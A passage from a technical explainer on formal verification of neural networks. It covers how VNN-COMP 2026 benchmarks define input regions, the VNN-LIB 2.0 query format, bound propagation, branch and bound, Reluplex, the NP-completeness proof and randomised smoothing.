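Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the newer benchmark with six networks, kept the training radii and selected instances by running time instead. He ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network, then drew ten instances per network from four bands of difficulty. The verifier had timed out on three of every ten selected instances, although it timed out in only 5% of the 60,000 runs.

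The practice extends beyond photographs. For a benchmark on electric power grids, the proposers changed both the region's size and the permitted error until a simple attack no longer easily found counterexamples.

Such instances are good for comparing verifiers. But the share of them that a verifier proves does not estimate how often a network is robust, because the selection removed many clearly safe regions and many clearly unsafe ones.

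### A few pixels changed at will

An L0 region limits how many pixels change but not by how much. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, define it as all images that differ from the reference image in at most $\varepsilon$ pixels, where $\varepsilon$ is now a whole number. Each changed pixel may take any permitted value, and in a colour image its three colour values count as one pixel. They study these regions because an attacker can cause a misclassification by altering a few well-chosen pixels.

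For the toy network, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=1$, the region around (0.8, 0.3) consists of two crossing line segments, one where $x_1$ varies and $x_2$ stays at 0.3, and one where $x_2$ varies and $x_1$ stays at 0.8. The specification is false because the network gives (0.8, 0.6) a score of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

The L0 region that allows changes to up to five pixels is a union of boxes, one for each choice of five pixels. Within a box, the chosen pixels can take any value in their full range, and all others keep their original values. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $2.4\times10^{12}$ such boxes. Their union is not convex. If two images each differ from the original in five pixels, with no pixel in common, their average generally differs from it in ten and therefore lies outside the region.

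Limits on the number of changed pixels stay small in practice because allowing a sixth pixel multiplies the number of ways to choose which pixels change by about 130. With a limit of five pixels, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of their candidate instances on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool.

A related benchmark avoids this explosion by choosing the pixels in advance. Stanley Bak, a developer of verifiers, proposed it for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A random number generator picks the pixels that may change, so each region is a single box. The regions range from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. In 2022 the largest covered about 95,000 values, because regions covering the whole image caused trouble for the public program that read the specification files.

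### Boxes in feet and radians

Some boxes have no reference input. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) allows any box as a precondition, with sides of any length. Separate limits for each input are useful when the inputs are physical quantities, because a single $\varepsilon$ would otherwise have to bound both a distance and an angle, for example.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and they trained networks totaling less than three megabytes as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten specifications for these networks, including the one with the 1,500 threshold that Albarghouthi reproduces.

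Each network has five inputs:

- $\rho$, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- $\theta$, the direction of the intruder relative to the own aircraft's heading, in radians;
- $\psi$, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading, in radians;
- $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second.

The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has 300 ReLU units and computes five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

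The third specification concerns an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the own aircraft. Its precondition is

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad -0.06\le\theta\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960,$$

and its postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees. At these speeds the aircraft would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. Katz and colleagues applied the specification to 42 of the networks. They left out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last another 60 seconds or more.

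This region describes a kind of encounter and is not centred on a data point. The postcondition also differs from robustness, because it rules out one answer but does not require the same answer throughout the region.

Limits written by hand can leave gaps. Headings run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so an intruder with $\psi=-3.13$ is closer to a head-on course than one with $\psi=3.10$, but the box excludes the intruder at $\psi=-3.13$.

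The ten regions vary greatly in size. In the fifth, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and the network must advise a strong right turn. The seventh covers every direction and heading, all distances up to 60,760 feet, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. There, the network must not advise strong turns when vertical separation will last 100 seconds. The sixth needs two boxes, one for intruders on each side.

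These limits came from domain knowledge. Two of the five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the networks. The team wanted to rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advice within one kind of encounter, and strong turns while the aircraft were still well separated vertically.

The second specification was too strict, even though it drew on expert knowledge. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The team found counterexamples on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory.

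Katz and colleagues also drew L-infinity balls around five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network. Two inputs had counterexamples within a radius of 0.05, while the network's advice stayed the same around the other three up to 0.1, the largest radius tested. The researchers expected that users would have to choose an acceptable radius separately for each input. A verifier can find the largest safe radius by trying one value after another, but the required radius has to be chosen independently of that result, because every network would meet a requirement set to its own largest safe radius.

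Collins Aerospace, an aviation company, combines regions around data with hand-set ranges. Its benchmark concerns networks that read sensor data over a time window and estimate how long an aircraft component will last. There are three types of specification:

- Robustness: between 2 and 16 inputs may change by 5% to 40% around a randomly chosen test example.
- Monotonicity: some inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20% from such an example, and the estimate must respect the expected ordering.
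- If-then: whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

In the robustness specifications, only a few inputs may change, so most sides of the box have length zero. The company explains why aviation needs such checks but gives no reason for the particular percentages.

### Paraphrases, generated images and camera movements

A sentence can't be changed by 1/255, so a program first has to turn it into a vector, called an embedding. The safeNLP benchmark uses 30-dimensional embeddings and two small networks. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries.

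Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) set out the method behind it in *NLP Verification*. They take a sentence from the class of interest and generate variants by changing characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. They embed all of these and record the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. These limits define the smallest box that contains every embedding, and the network must assign every point in the box to the right class. For example, embeddings at (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5) give a box that runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second.

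The region's size depends on how far apart the variants lie, not on a chosen radius, so the people who choose the paraphrasing program and the embedding also control the region. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit more closely than a box, but computing it precisely in so many dimensions is infeasible. *ANTONIO* (2023), which introduced the tool that generates these boxes, proposes tightening them by rotating them, grouping similar sentences, or reducing the number of dimensions.

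Casadio and colleagues compared the boxes with equal-sided regions around single embeddings. Smaller equal-sided regions were easier to verify but contained fewer embeddings of new sentences. The boxes did better on both measures, partly because their size was more suitable and partly because their shape fitted the paraphrases.

Most points in such a box still correspond to no sentence, and a bad paraphrase can put the wrong sentences inside. For example, the language model Vicuna paraphrased a message asking whether the user was chatting to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If this paraphrase is used to define the box, the specification requires the network to misclassify it.

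For images, a second network can produce the changes. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator $G$, trained on examples of a change such as fog or blur. It takes an image $x$ and a short vector, the latent code, that controls how the change appears. The region around $x$ is

$$S(x)=\{\,G(x,\ \mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)) : \lVert z\rVert\le\delta\,\}.$$

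Two other networks compute $\mu(x)$, the average code for changes to this image, and $\sigma(x)$, the typical spread of those codes. The vector $z$ moves the code away from the average, and $\delta$ limits how far. A verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one network with input $z$. The precondition is then an ordinary ball, although the set of images it produces has no simple description in pixels. Because $\sigma(x)$ varies between images, the same $\delta$ gives some images larger regions than others.

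In the competition's version, the generator shears MNIST digits, which slants them. The benchmark's creators choose $\delta$, but the training data and the generator determine what $\delta$ means. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. A person can at least inspect a counterexample to see whether the classifier misclassified a reasonable image or the generator produced a bad one. Even a well-trained generator is guaranteed only to approximate most real changes, and only under certain assumptions, so a real image may lie just outside the region.

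In 2022 the VeriNet team added layers in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier to compute smooth brightness changes across the image. These layers use a formula rather than a learned generator. The resulting network has 16 inputs instead of 3,072, and the region is an L-infinity ball of radius 0.06 in those 16 inputs.

The MetaRoom benchmark builds its regions from small camera movements. It uses a dense three-dimensional map of a room to calculate the picture from any nearby camera position. As the camera moves or turns slightly, the lowest and highest values of each pixel over the whole movement set the limits of a box. The network must still recognise which of 20 kinds of object is in view.

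The movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 0.00025 degrees, which shifts the line of sight by less than a twentieth of a millimetre at ten metres. The creators do not say why they chose these values. One likely reason is that when an object's edge crosses a pixel, the pixel's limits suddenly have to include both the object's colour and the background's.

The box is also much larger than the set of pictures it came from. A camera movement has one degree of freedom, but the box lets 5,376 values vary independently, so most images in it could not result from any camera movement. A proof for the box covers every movement in the range, but a counterexample may be one of those impossible images.

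### A count of the 2026 benchmarks

VNN-COMP 2026 had 30 benchmarks, up from 25 a year earlier, and Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of them. The table below puts each of these 23 in one row, according to where most of its preconditions come from. The first row is for benchmarks whose regions are built from particular examples, whether in pixels, embeddings or some other space. The second is for those where someone set input ranges without starting from an example, and the third is for those whose regions cover the states a controlled system can be in. The last row is for benchmarks whose networks or properties were invented to test verifiers.

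| Origin of the precondition | Benchmarks | Number | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood of a data point | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, Challenging Certified Training, CORA, Traffic Signs, VGGNet16, YOLO, ReluSplitter, MetaRoom, distribution shift, safeNLP, ml4acopf, Collins RUL | 14 | 2,478 |
| Hand-set box | ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, cGAN, LinearizeNN | 4 | 461 |
| State space | cersyve, LSNC-ReLU | 2 | 92 |
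| Synthetic | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench | 3 | 192 |

Neighbourhoods of data points thus account for 14 of the 23 benchmarks and 77% of the 3,223 instances. Without safeNLP, which supplies 1,080 instances, their share of instances falls to 65%.

Two placements in the first row are debatable. Collins RUL includes if-then ranges. ReluSplitter rewrites networks from older benchmarks to make them harder to verify, and it takes some of its problems from ACAS Xu. If both were moved, the first row would still have 12 of 23 benchmarks. The seven benchmarks without a description contain another 395 instances.

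Most of the hand-set boxes come from applications. NN4Sys includes networks that predict where a database has stored a record, and its specifications limit the prediction error over intervals of inputs. In cGAN, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network must estimate nearly the same distance from the picture. LinearizeNN checks a controller for taxiing aircraft against simpler linear models, each for a different part of the input space.

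People have less freedom to choose a convenient region size when a guarantee has to hold everywhere. The cersyve benchmark checks safety certificates, which are networks meant to identify states from which a controlled system can remain safe. Their properties must hold throughout a bounded state space with two to six dimensions. LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a small flying robot. Its regions are random ring-shaped parts of the state space that the controller has to handle.

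The sizes of the regions in the synthetic benchmarks have no meaning outside the test. In SAT ReLU, each input ranges from 0 to 1 because the network encodes a logic puzzle whose answer is already known. TLL Verify Bench lets each of its two inputs range from $-2$ to 2 and compares the output with a random number.

People who entered a verifier in the 2026 competition proposed or helped propose 13 of the 23 described benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team was involved in seven. Collins Aerospace is the only company among the named proposers. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it.

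## How does a verifier check a region?

A region contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one. Most verifiers instead search for a counterexample, using methods that rule out whole sets of inputs at once. If they rule out the entire region, they have proved the specification.

### From a region to a query

To search for a counterexample to a specification with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, the verifier receives the query

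$$P(x)\ \text{ and not }\ Q(x,f(x))$$

and looks for an $x$ that makes it true. If it finds one, it answers "satisfiable" and returns the input as a counterexample. If it can show that there is none, it answers "unsatisfiable", which means that it has proved the specification.

For a robustness region, "not $Q$" means the margin over at least one rival class is zero or negative. With ten classes, "not $Q$" consists of nine comparisons joined by "or", and a proof has to rule out all nine.

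A new toy network is small enough to check by hand with every method below. Its two ReLU units compute

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2).$$

Class A scores $h_1+0.1$ and class B scores $h_2$, so the margin of A over B is $m=h_1-h_2+0.1$. The reference input is (1, 0.5), where the margin is 1.1 and the network predicts A. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the region is the square with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The verifier checks whether this square contains an input with $m\le0$.

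Verifiers read such queries in a file format called VNN-LIB. In version 2.0, apart from an opening line with the version number, this one looks as follows:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.5))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

The network is in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. The declaration gives only the names, types and shapes of the network's input and output, each of which is one row of two numbers. Indices start at 0, so X[0,0] is $x_1$ and X[0,1] is $x_2$. The two entries of Y are the scores of A and B. The first four assertions describe the region, and the last is the negated postcondition.

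The person or program that writes the file has to do the negating. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues criticised this in version 1.0 in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), and version 2.0 still works the same way. Someone who forgets to negate asks for an input in the square that the network assigns to A, and the verifier returns a correctly classified input as a "counterexample". Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, avoid the problem by letting people write the "for every" form and link it to a data set.

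Query files can also be very long. VNN-LIB 1.0 uses a separate variable for every coordinate, so an MNIST image alone needs 1,568 limits. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness specification that takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out its theory. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and the developers of different verifiers supported incompatible variants of it. Version 2.0 has a grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

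It also has types, so a query can now declare its numbers as, say, 32-bit floating-point numbers. Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, but many verifiers analyze them as if the arithmetic were exact. Declaring the numbers as `real`, as in the fragment above, explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding.

The formal semantics defines what a query means mathematically. This was difficult to write because the meaning depends on what the ONNX file computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics of its own. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. Roy and colleagues instead listed what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function that a file represents, and defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list, so a new release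 of ONNX doesn't require a new release of VNN-LIB. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to test it for internal consistency.

A query can also refer to several networks. This helps with global robustness, which needs two copies of the same network. Under version 1.0, people had to merge the copies into a single ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one they would deploy. Now they can declare a second network as `equal-to` the first, which also lets the verifier reuse limits computed for one copy on the other. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also constrain neurons inside a network.

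According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file. Verifiers could process most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not support.

### Bounding the margin

A verifier can try to answer the query with little computation by finding a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If this bound is positive, no counterexample exists.

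Interval bound propagation does this layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it finds the lower limit by taking the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. Over the square, $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and $x_1-x_2$ between $-0.5$ and 1.5. Hence $h_1$ is at least 0.5 and $h_2$ at most 1.5, which gives

$$m\ \ge\ 0.5-1.5+0.1=-0.9.$$

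This leaves the query undecided. The limit is poor because $h_1$ reaches its minimum at (0.5, 0) and $h_2$ its maximum at (1.5, 0), and no single input produces both values. Once the method replaces each neuron with an interval, it can no longer use the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both depend on $x_1$.

Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by bounding each neuron with a linear expression in the inputs. The best-known version is CROWN, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends. CROWN first sorts the ReLU units by the bounds on their inputs. Units that stay on or stay off across the whole region are stable, and CROWN treats them exactly. A unit whose input can have either sign is unstable, and CROWN has to approximate it.

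In the example, the first unit is always on and the second is unstable. If its input $z$ can be anything from $l$ to $u$, with $l<0<u$, then its output never lies above the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph:

$$\max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

With $l=-0.5$ and $u=1.5$, this becomes $h_2\le0.75(x_1-x_2)+0.375$. Substituting it into the margin gives

$$m\ \ge\ (x_1+x_2)-0.75(x_1-x_2)-0.375+0.1\ =\ 0.25x_1+1.75x_2-0.275.$$

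Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum over the square is $-0.15$, at (0.5, 0). The query is still undecided, but the lower bound is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces the ReLU units of the last hidden layer by lines, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's inputs are left. The margin is then at least some linear expression $a\cdot x+c$, whose minimum over an L-infinity ball has a simple formula:

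$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ (a\cdot x+c)\ =\ a\cdot x_0+c-\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|.$$

For the toy network, this is $1.125-0.275-0.5\times2=-0.15$, as before.

The sign of a unit's coefficient determines whether CROWN needs a line above the unit's graph or below it. In the example, $h_2$ has a negative coefficient in the margin, so CROWN needs an upper line. An unstable unit with a positive coefficient needs a lower line, and any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the limit. Stopping the ascent early is still sound, because any slope in this range gives a valid limit.

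The choice of method affects how large a region the verifier can prove safe. For the toy network, interval bounds prove the region safe for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.275, and linear bounds prove it safe for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.45. The region is actually safe up to 0.55.

A linear programming solver, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, can also compute the bounds. For an unstable unit with output $h$, it can use the upper line, $h\ge0$ and $h\ge z$ together. This can give tighter bounds than CROWN, which uses only one lower line per unit, although both methods give $-0.15$ in the toy example. Linear programming is hard to run in parallel on graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues say that CROWN can be a few orders of magnitude faster.

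### Splitting into cases

The upper line is loosest in the middle, near the point where the unit switches on. Splitting the problem at that point removes the approximation altogether:

- If $x_1-x_2\ge0$, then $h_2=x_1-x_2$ and $m=2x_2+0.1$, which is at least 0.1 on the square.
- If $x_1-x_2<0$, then $h_2=0$ and $m=x_1+x_2+0.1$, which is at least 0.6 on the square.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, and the margin is positive in both, so the region is safe.

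Branch and bound applies the same idea to large networks. It keeps a list of undecided subproblems, starting with the original problem. It takes a subproblem from the list and computes a lower limit on the margin. If the limit is positive, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise the method splits it in two, with an unstable unit on in one and off in the other, and adds both to the list. Once the list is empty, the method has proved the specification. If all the units in a subproblem have fixed states, the network is linear there, and a linear program can settle the subproblem exactly. The method is therefore complete, although with $k$ unstable units it may have to consider $2^k$ combinations.

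In practice the method usually needs far fewer subproblems. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* lists tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 subproblems for five networks that classify digits or small photographs. The number depends heavily on which unit the method splits first. One common rule estimates how much splitting each unit would improve the limit, and another computes bounds for only the few most promising units.

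The same study also tried to reduce the computation along each path of the tree. The lower limit on the margin nearly always rises from one split to the next, so a verifier can split several units at once, check whether the limit has become positive, and go back if it has made more splits than necessary. This reduced average running time by 17% to 30% compared with two leading tools.

A verifier can also split the region by dividing the range of an input coordinate. This works well for networks with few inputs but can be wasteful. In the toy example, a verifier using interval bounds alone would have to cut the square into at least 11 vertical strips of equal width, because each strip has to be narrower than 0.1, while splitting on the second unit took two cases.

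### Making use of the splits

The limit of 0.6 in the second case comes from the corner (0.5, 0), which belongs to the first case because $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ there. Ordinary bound propagation cannot exclude this corner because it cannot use the condition on $x_1$ and $x_2$ that separates the two cases. Linear programming can use it, but requires much more computation for each subproblem.

The method of Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN, brings the split into the linear expression with an extra weight. In the second case $x_1-x_2$ is negative, so adding $\beta(x_1-x_2)$ to the margin can only lower it, for any $\beta\ge0$. The minimum of

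$$x_1+x_2+0.1+\beta(x_1-x_2)$$

over the whole square is therefore a valid lower limit for the case. With $\beta=0$ this is the old limit of 0.6. With $\beta=1$ the expression becomes $2x_1+0.1$, whose minimum is 1.1, and no other $\beta$ does better. The true margin in this case does come arbitrarily close to 1.1, near (0.5, 0.5).

In a real network, every split unit gets its own $\beta$, and gradient ascent adjusts them all to improve the limit, which reduces the number of further splits. As with the slopes, any permitted value gives a sound limit. The $\beta$ values also help when splits contradict each other, for example by requiring two units to be on when they can never be on together. No input belongs to such a subproblem, and a large enough $\beta$ can push its limit above zero, so the verifier discards it instead of splitting it again.

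The toy example didn't need this step, because 0.6 was already positive. On benchmarks with small photographs, Wang and colleagues found branch and bound up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programming. Even if branch and bound stops early, the lowest limit among the remaining subproblems is valid for the whole region.

Cutting planes are another way to tighten the limits. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for everything the real network can do but excludes some of what the approximation allows. At (0.5, 0), the upper line permits $h_2$ to be 0.75, although its real value there is 0.5. The inequality

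$$h_2\ \le\ x_1-0.5x_2$$

holds everywhere in the square, because $x_2$ is never negative and $x_1$ is never less than half of $x_2$. It excludes the value 0.75, and with it the margin is at least $1.5x_2+0.1$, which is at least 0.1. One well-chosen inequality thus proves the region safe without any split. Finding good ones in a network with thousands of neurons is much harder. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines two techniques for this with branch and bound.

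### Finding a counterexample

None of these methods can prove the region with $\varepsilon=0.6$ safe, because it now includes the point (1, $-0.1$), which the network classifies as B. At that point, $h_1=0.9$ and $h_2=1.1$, so the margin is $-0.1$.

An attack finds this point immediately. Around the reference input, both units are on and the margin is $2x_2+0.1$, so lowering $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed reduces it fastest. The lowest $x_2$ in the region is $-0.1$. Verifiers often run an attack first, because a counterexample shows that no proof exists.

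The formula also gives the exact safe radius. The margin is positive when $x_2$ is above $-0.05$, and the lowest $x_2$ in the region is $0.5-\varepsilon$, so the region is safe for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.55.

### Exact encodings

Instead of writing its own search, a verifier can describe the network exactly and hand the description to a general solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables may take only whole-number values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a standard encoding, which for the second unit of the toy network is

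$$x_1-x_2=h_2-s,\quad h_2\ge0,\quad s\ge0,\quad h_2\le1.5\,(1-b),\quad s\le0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ must be 0 or 1. If $b=0$, then $s$ must be 0 and $h_2$ equals $x_1-x_2$, so the unit is on. If $b=1$, then $h_2$ must be 0 and the unit is off. The solver minimises $m$ under these constraints and gets exactly 0.1.

Solvers for such problems also use branch and bound. They first allow $b$ to be any number between 0 and 1, which here gives the same upper line as CROWN, and then split on $b$. The constants 1.5 and 0.5 are the limits on the unit's input. Replacing both with 100 keeps the encoding correct but lowers the first limit on the margin from $-0.15$ to $-49.65$. Modern verifiers therefore compute tight limits with bound propagation before they build the encoding. α,β-CROWN does this for its smaller networks.

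Another approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for a particular kind of mathematics, in this case linear arithmetic. An ordinary SMT solver treats each ReLU unit as a choice between on and off. A network from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has 300 of these units, which gives up to $2^{300}$ combinations.

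*Reluplex* introduced a way to put off these choices. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear inequalities that starts with values that may break some limits and corrects those values one at a time. Reluplex uses separate variables for a unit's input and output, and temporarily allows them to have values that don't match the unit's function.

A simplified run of the algorithm on the toy network with $\varepsilon=0.6$ starts at (1, 0.5), where $h_1=1.5$, $h_2=0.5$ and the margin is 1.1. To bring the margin down to 0, the algorithm sets $h_2$ to 1.6 but leaves that unit's input, $x_1-x_2$, at 0.5. It then repairs the unit by raising the input to 1.6, for example with $x_1=1.5$ and $x_2=-0.1$. That changes $h_1$ to 1.4 and the margin to $-0.1$. All the equations hold and every variable is within its limits, so the algorithm has found a counterexample without deciding in advance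 whether any unit was on or off.

If repairs to the same unit keep failing, the algorithm splits on it, which in the experiments happened after five repairs. The algorithm also tightens the limits on all variables as it goes, and after splits on about 10% of the units, the new limits often fixed the states of all the others. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which split caused it and undoes everything since. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, trying alternatives for the sixth, seventh and eighth would not resolve it.

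Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Two SMT solvers answered none, and two others answered two each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three, each in about a second, but timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. This may be partly because its encoding used a very large constant instead of tight bounds. Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

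The real specifications took longer to check. The specification about an intruder straight ahead took about 11 minutes per network on average. The one with the 1,500 threshold took more than two and a half hours per network and about 1.5 million splits in total. The verifier timed out on four of the 45 networks for that specification.

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, also accepts other piecewise linear functions, such as the maximum of several numbers, and adds bound propagation to the search. Most current verifiers mix methods like this. Albarghouthi divides the field into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which approximate, but branch and bound gets complete answers by approximating repeatedly.

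| Method | Complete? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | No | About as much as running the network twice |
| Linear bounds (CROWN, α-CROWN) | No | One backward pass for the margin, plus more for the limits on hidden neurons |
| Linear programming | No | Polynomial, but slow on large networks |
| Branch and bound (β-CROWN) | Yes | Up to $2^k$ subproblems for $k$ unstable units |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | One yes-or-no variable per unstable unit, exponential at worst |
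| SMT solving (Reluplex, Marabou) | Yes | Up to millions of simplex steps, and exponentially many splits at worst |

Cutting planes can tighten most of these methods but do not usually settle a query by themselves. "Complete" here assumes exact arithmetic.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

All the complete methods take exponential time in the worst case because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, and that a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The usual proof shows that a small ReLU network can encode one of these problems, 3-SAT.

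A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses about variables that are true or false. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use an example that, with the variables renumbered, reads

$$(X_1\text{ or }X_2\text{ or }X_3)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not }X_1\text{ or }X_2\text{ or not }X_3)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not }X_2\text{ or }X_3\text{ or }X_4).$$

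The network gets one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not $X_i$" becomes $1-x_i$. Each clause gets one ReLU unit, which for the first clause computes

$$c_1=\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2-x_3).$$

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. The units $c_2$ and $c_3$ do the same for the other clauses. Two more units per variable compute

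$$\max(0,\tfrac12-x_i)+\max(0,x_i-\tfrac12)=\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|,$$

which reaches its highest value, $\tfrac12$, only when $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1.

To turn this into a robustness region, divide the parts between two classes:

$$\text{A}:\ \ 2+c_1+c_2+c_3,\qquad\quad \text{B}:\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|.$$

The reference input is 0.5 in all four coordinates, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The score of A is at least 2 and equals 2 only where all the clause units are off. The score of B is at most 2 and equals 2 only where every input is 0 or 1. The margin is therefore zero exactly at the inputs that represent a solution of the formula, and positive everywhere else in the region. For example, (0, 1, 1, 0) makes all three clauses true, so both scores are 2 there and the region is not safe. The region would be safe if the formula had no solution.

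This network has 11 ReLU units. In general, the construction uses two ReLU units per variable and one per clause, so a verifier that was complete and always fast could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Without the units that compute $|x_i-\tfrac12|$, a verifier could set every input to 0.5. Each clause would then add up to 1.5, its unit would be off, and every formula would appear to have a solution. The original proof in *Reluplex* has this flaw. It includes units meant to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these units allow every value in between. Their corrected proof confirms the result.

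Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the argument, that a solution is easy to check. *Reluplex* checks the counterexample itself, without ruling out that it might need an enormous number of digits. Their proof instead starts from a list of which ReLU units are on. Fixing this list makes the network linear, so a linear program can find a counterexample that matches the list, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, however many inputs the network has.

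The problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks whose weights and constants are limited to one negative value, zero and one positive value.

In October 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch discussed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *Computational Complexity*. The refutation leaves NP-completeness intact, but lower bounds that assumed 3-SAT takes exponential time lose their support. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) contains one such bound for ReLU networks.

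### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about a modified classifier instead of the original network. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network predicts class $c$ for noisy copies of $x_0$ with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$. The smoothed classifier then predicts $c$ everywhere within an L2 distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x_0$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, this distance is about 0.32. The original network may still misclassify inputs within this distance. In practice, the verifier estimates $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, for example 99.9%. The method only needs to run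 the network many times, so it works on networks too large for the other methods.

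## How far does checking get, and can the verdicts be trusted?

At VNN-COMP 2026, the latest round of the annual competition, the best verifiers settled more than 90% of instances, though many of the networks were small. A claimed proof can still be wrong, because verifiers have bugs and often assume a different arithmetic from the one the network runs in.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report that a verifier gained 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and got nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier scored 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

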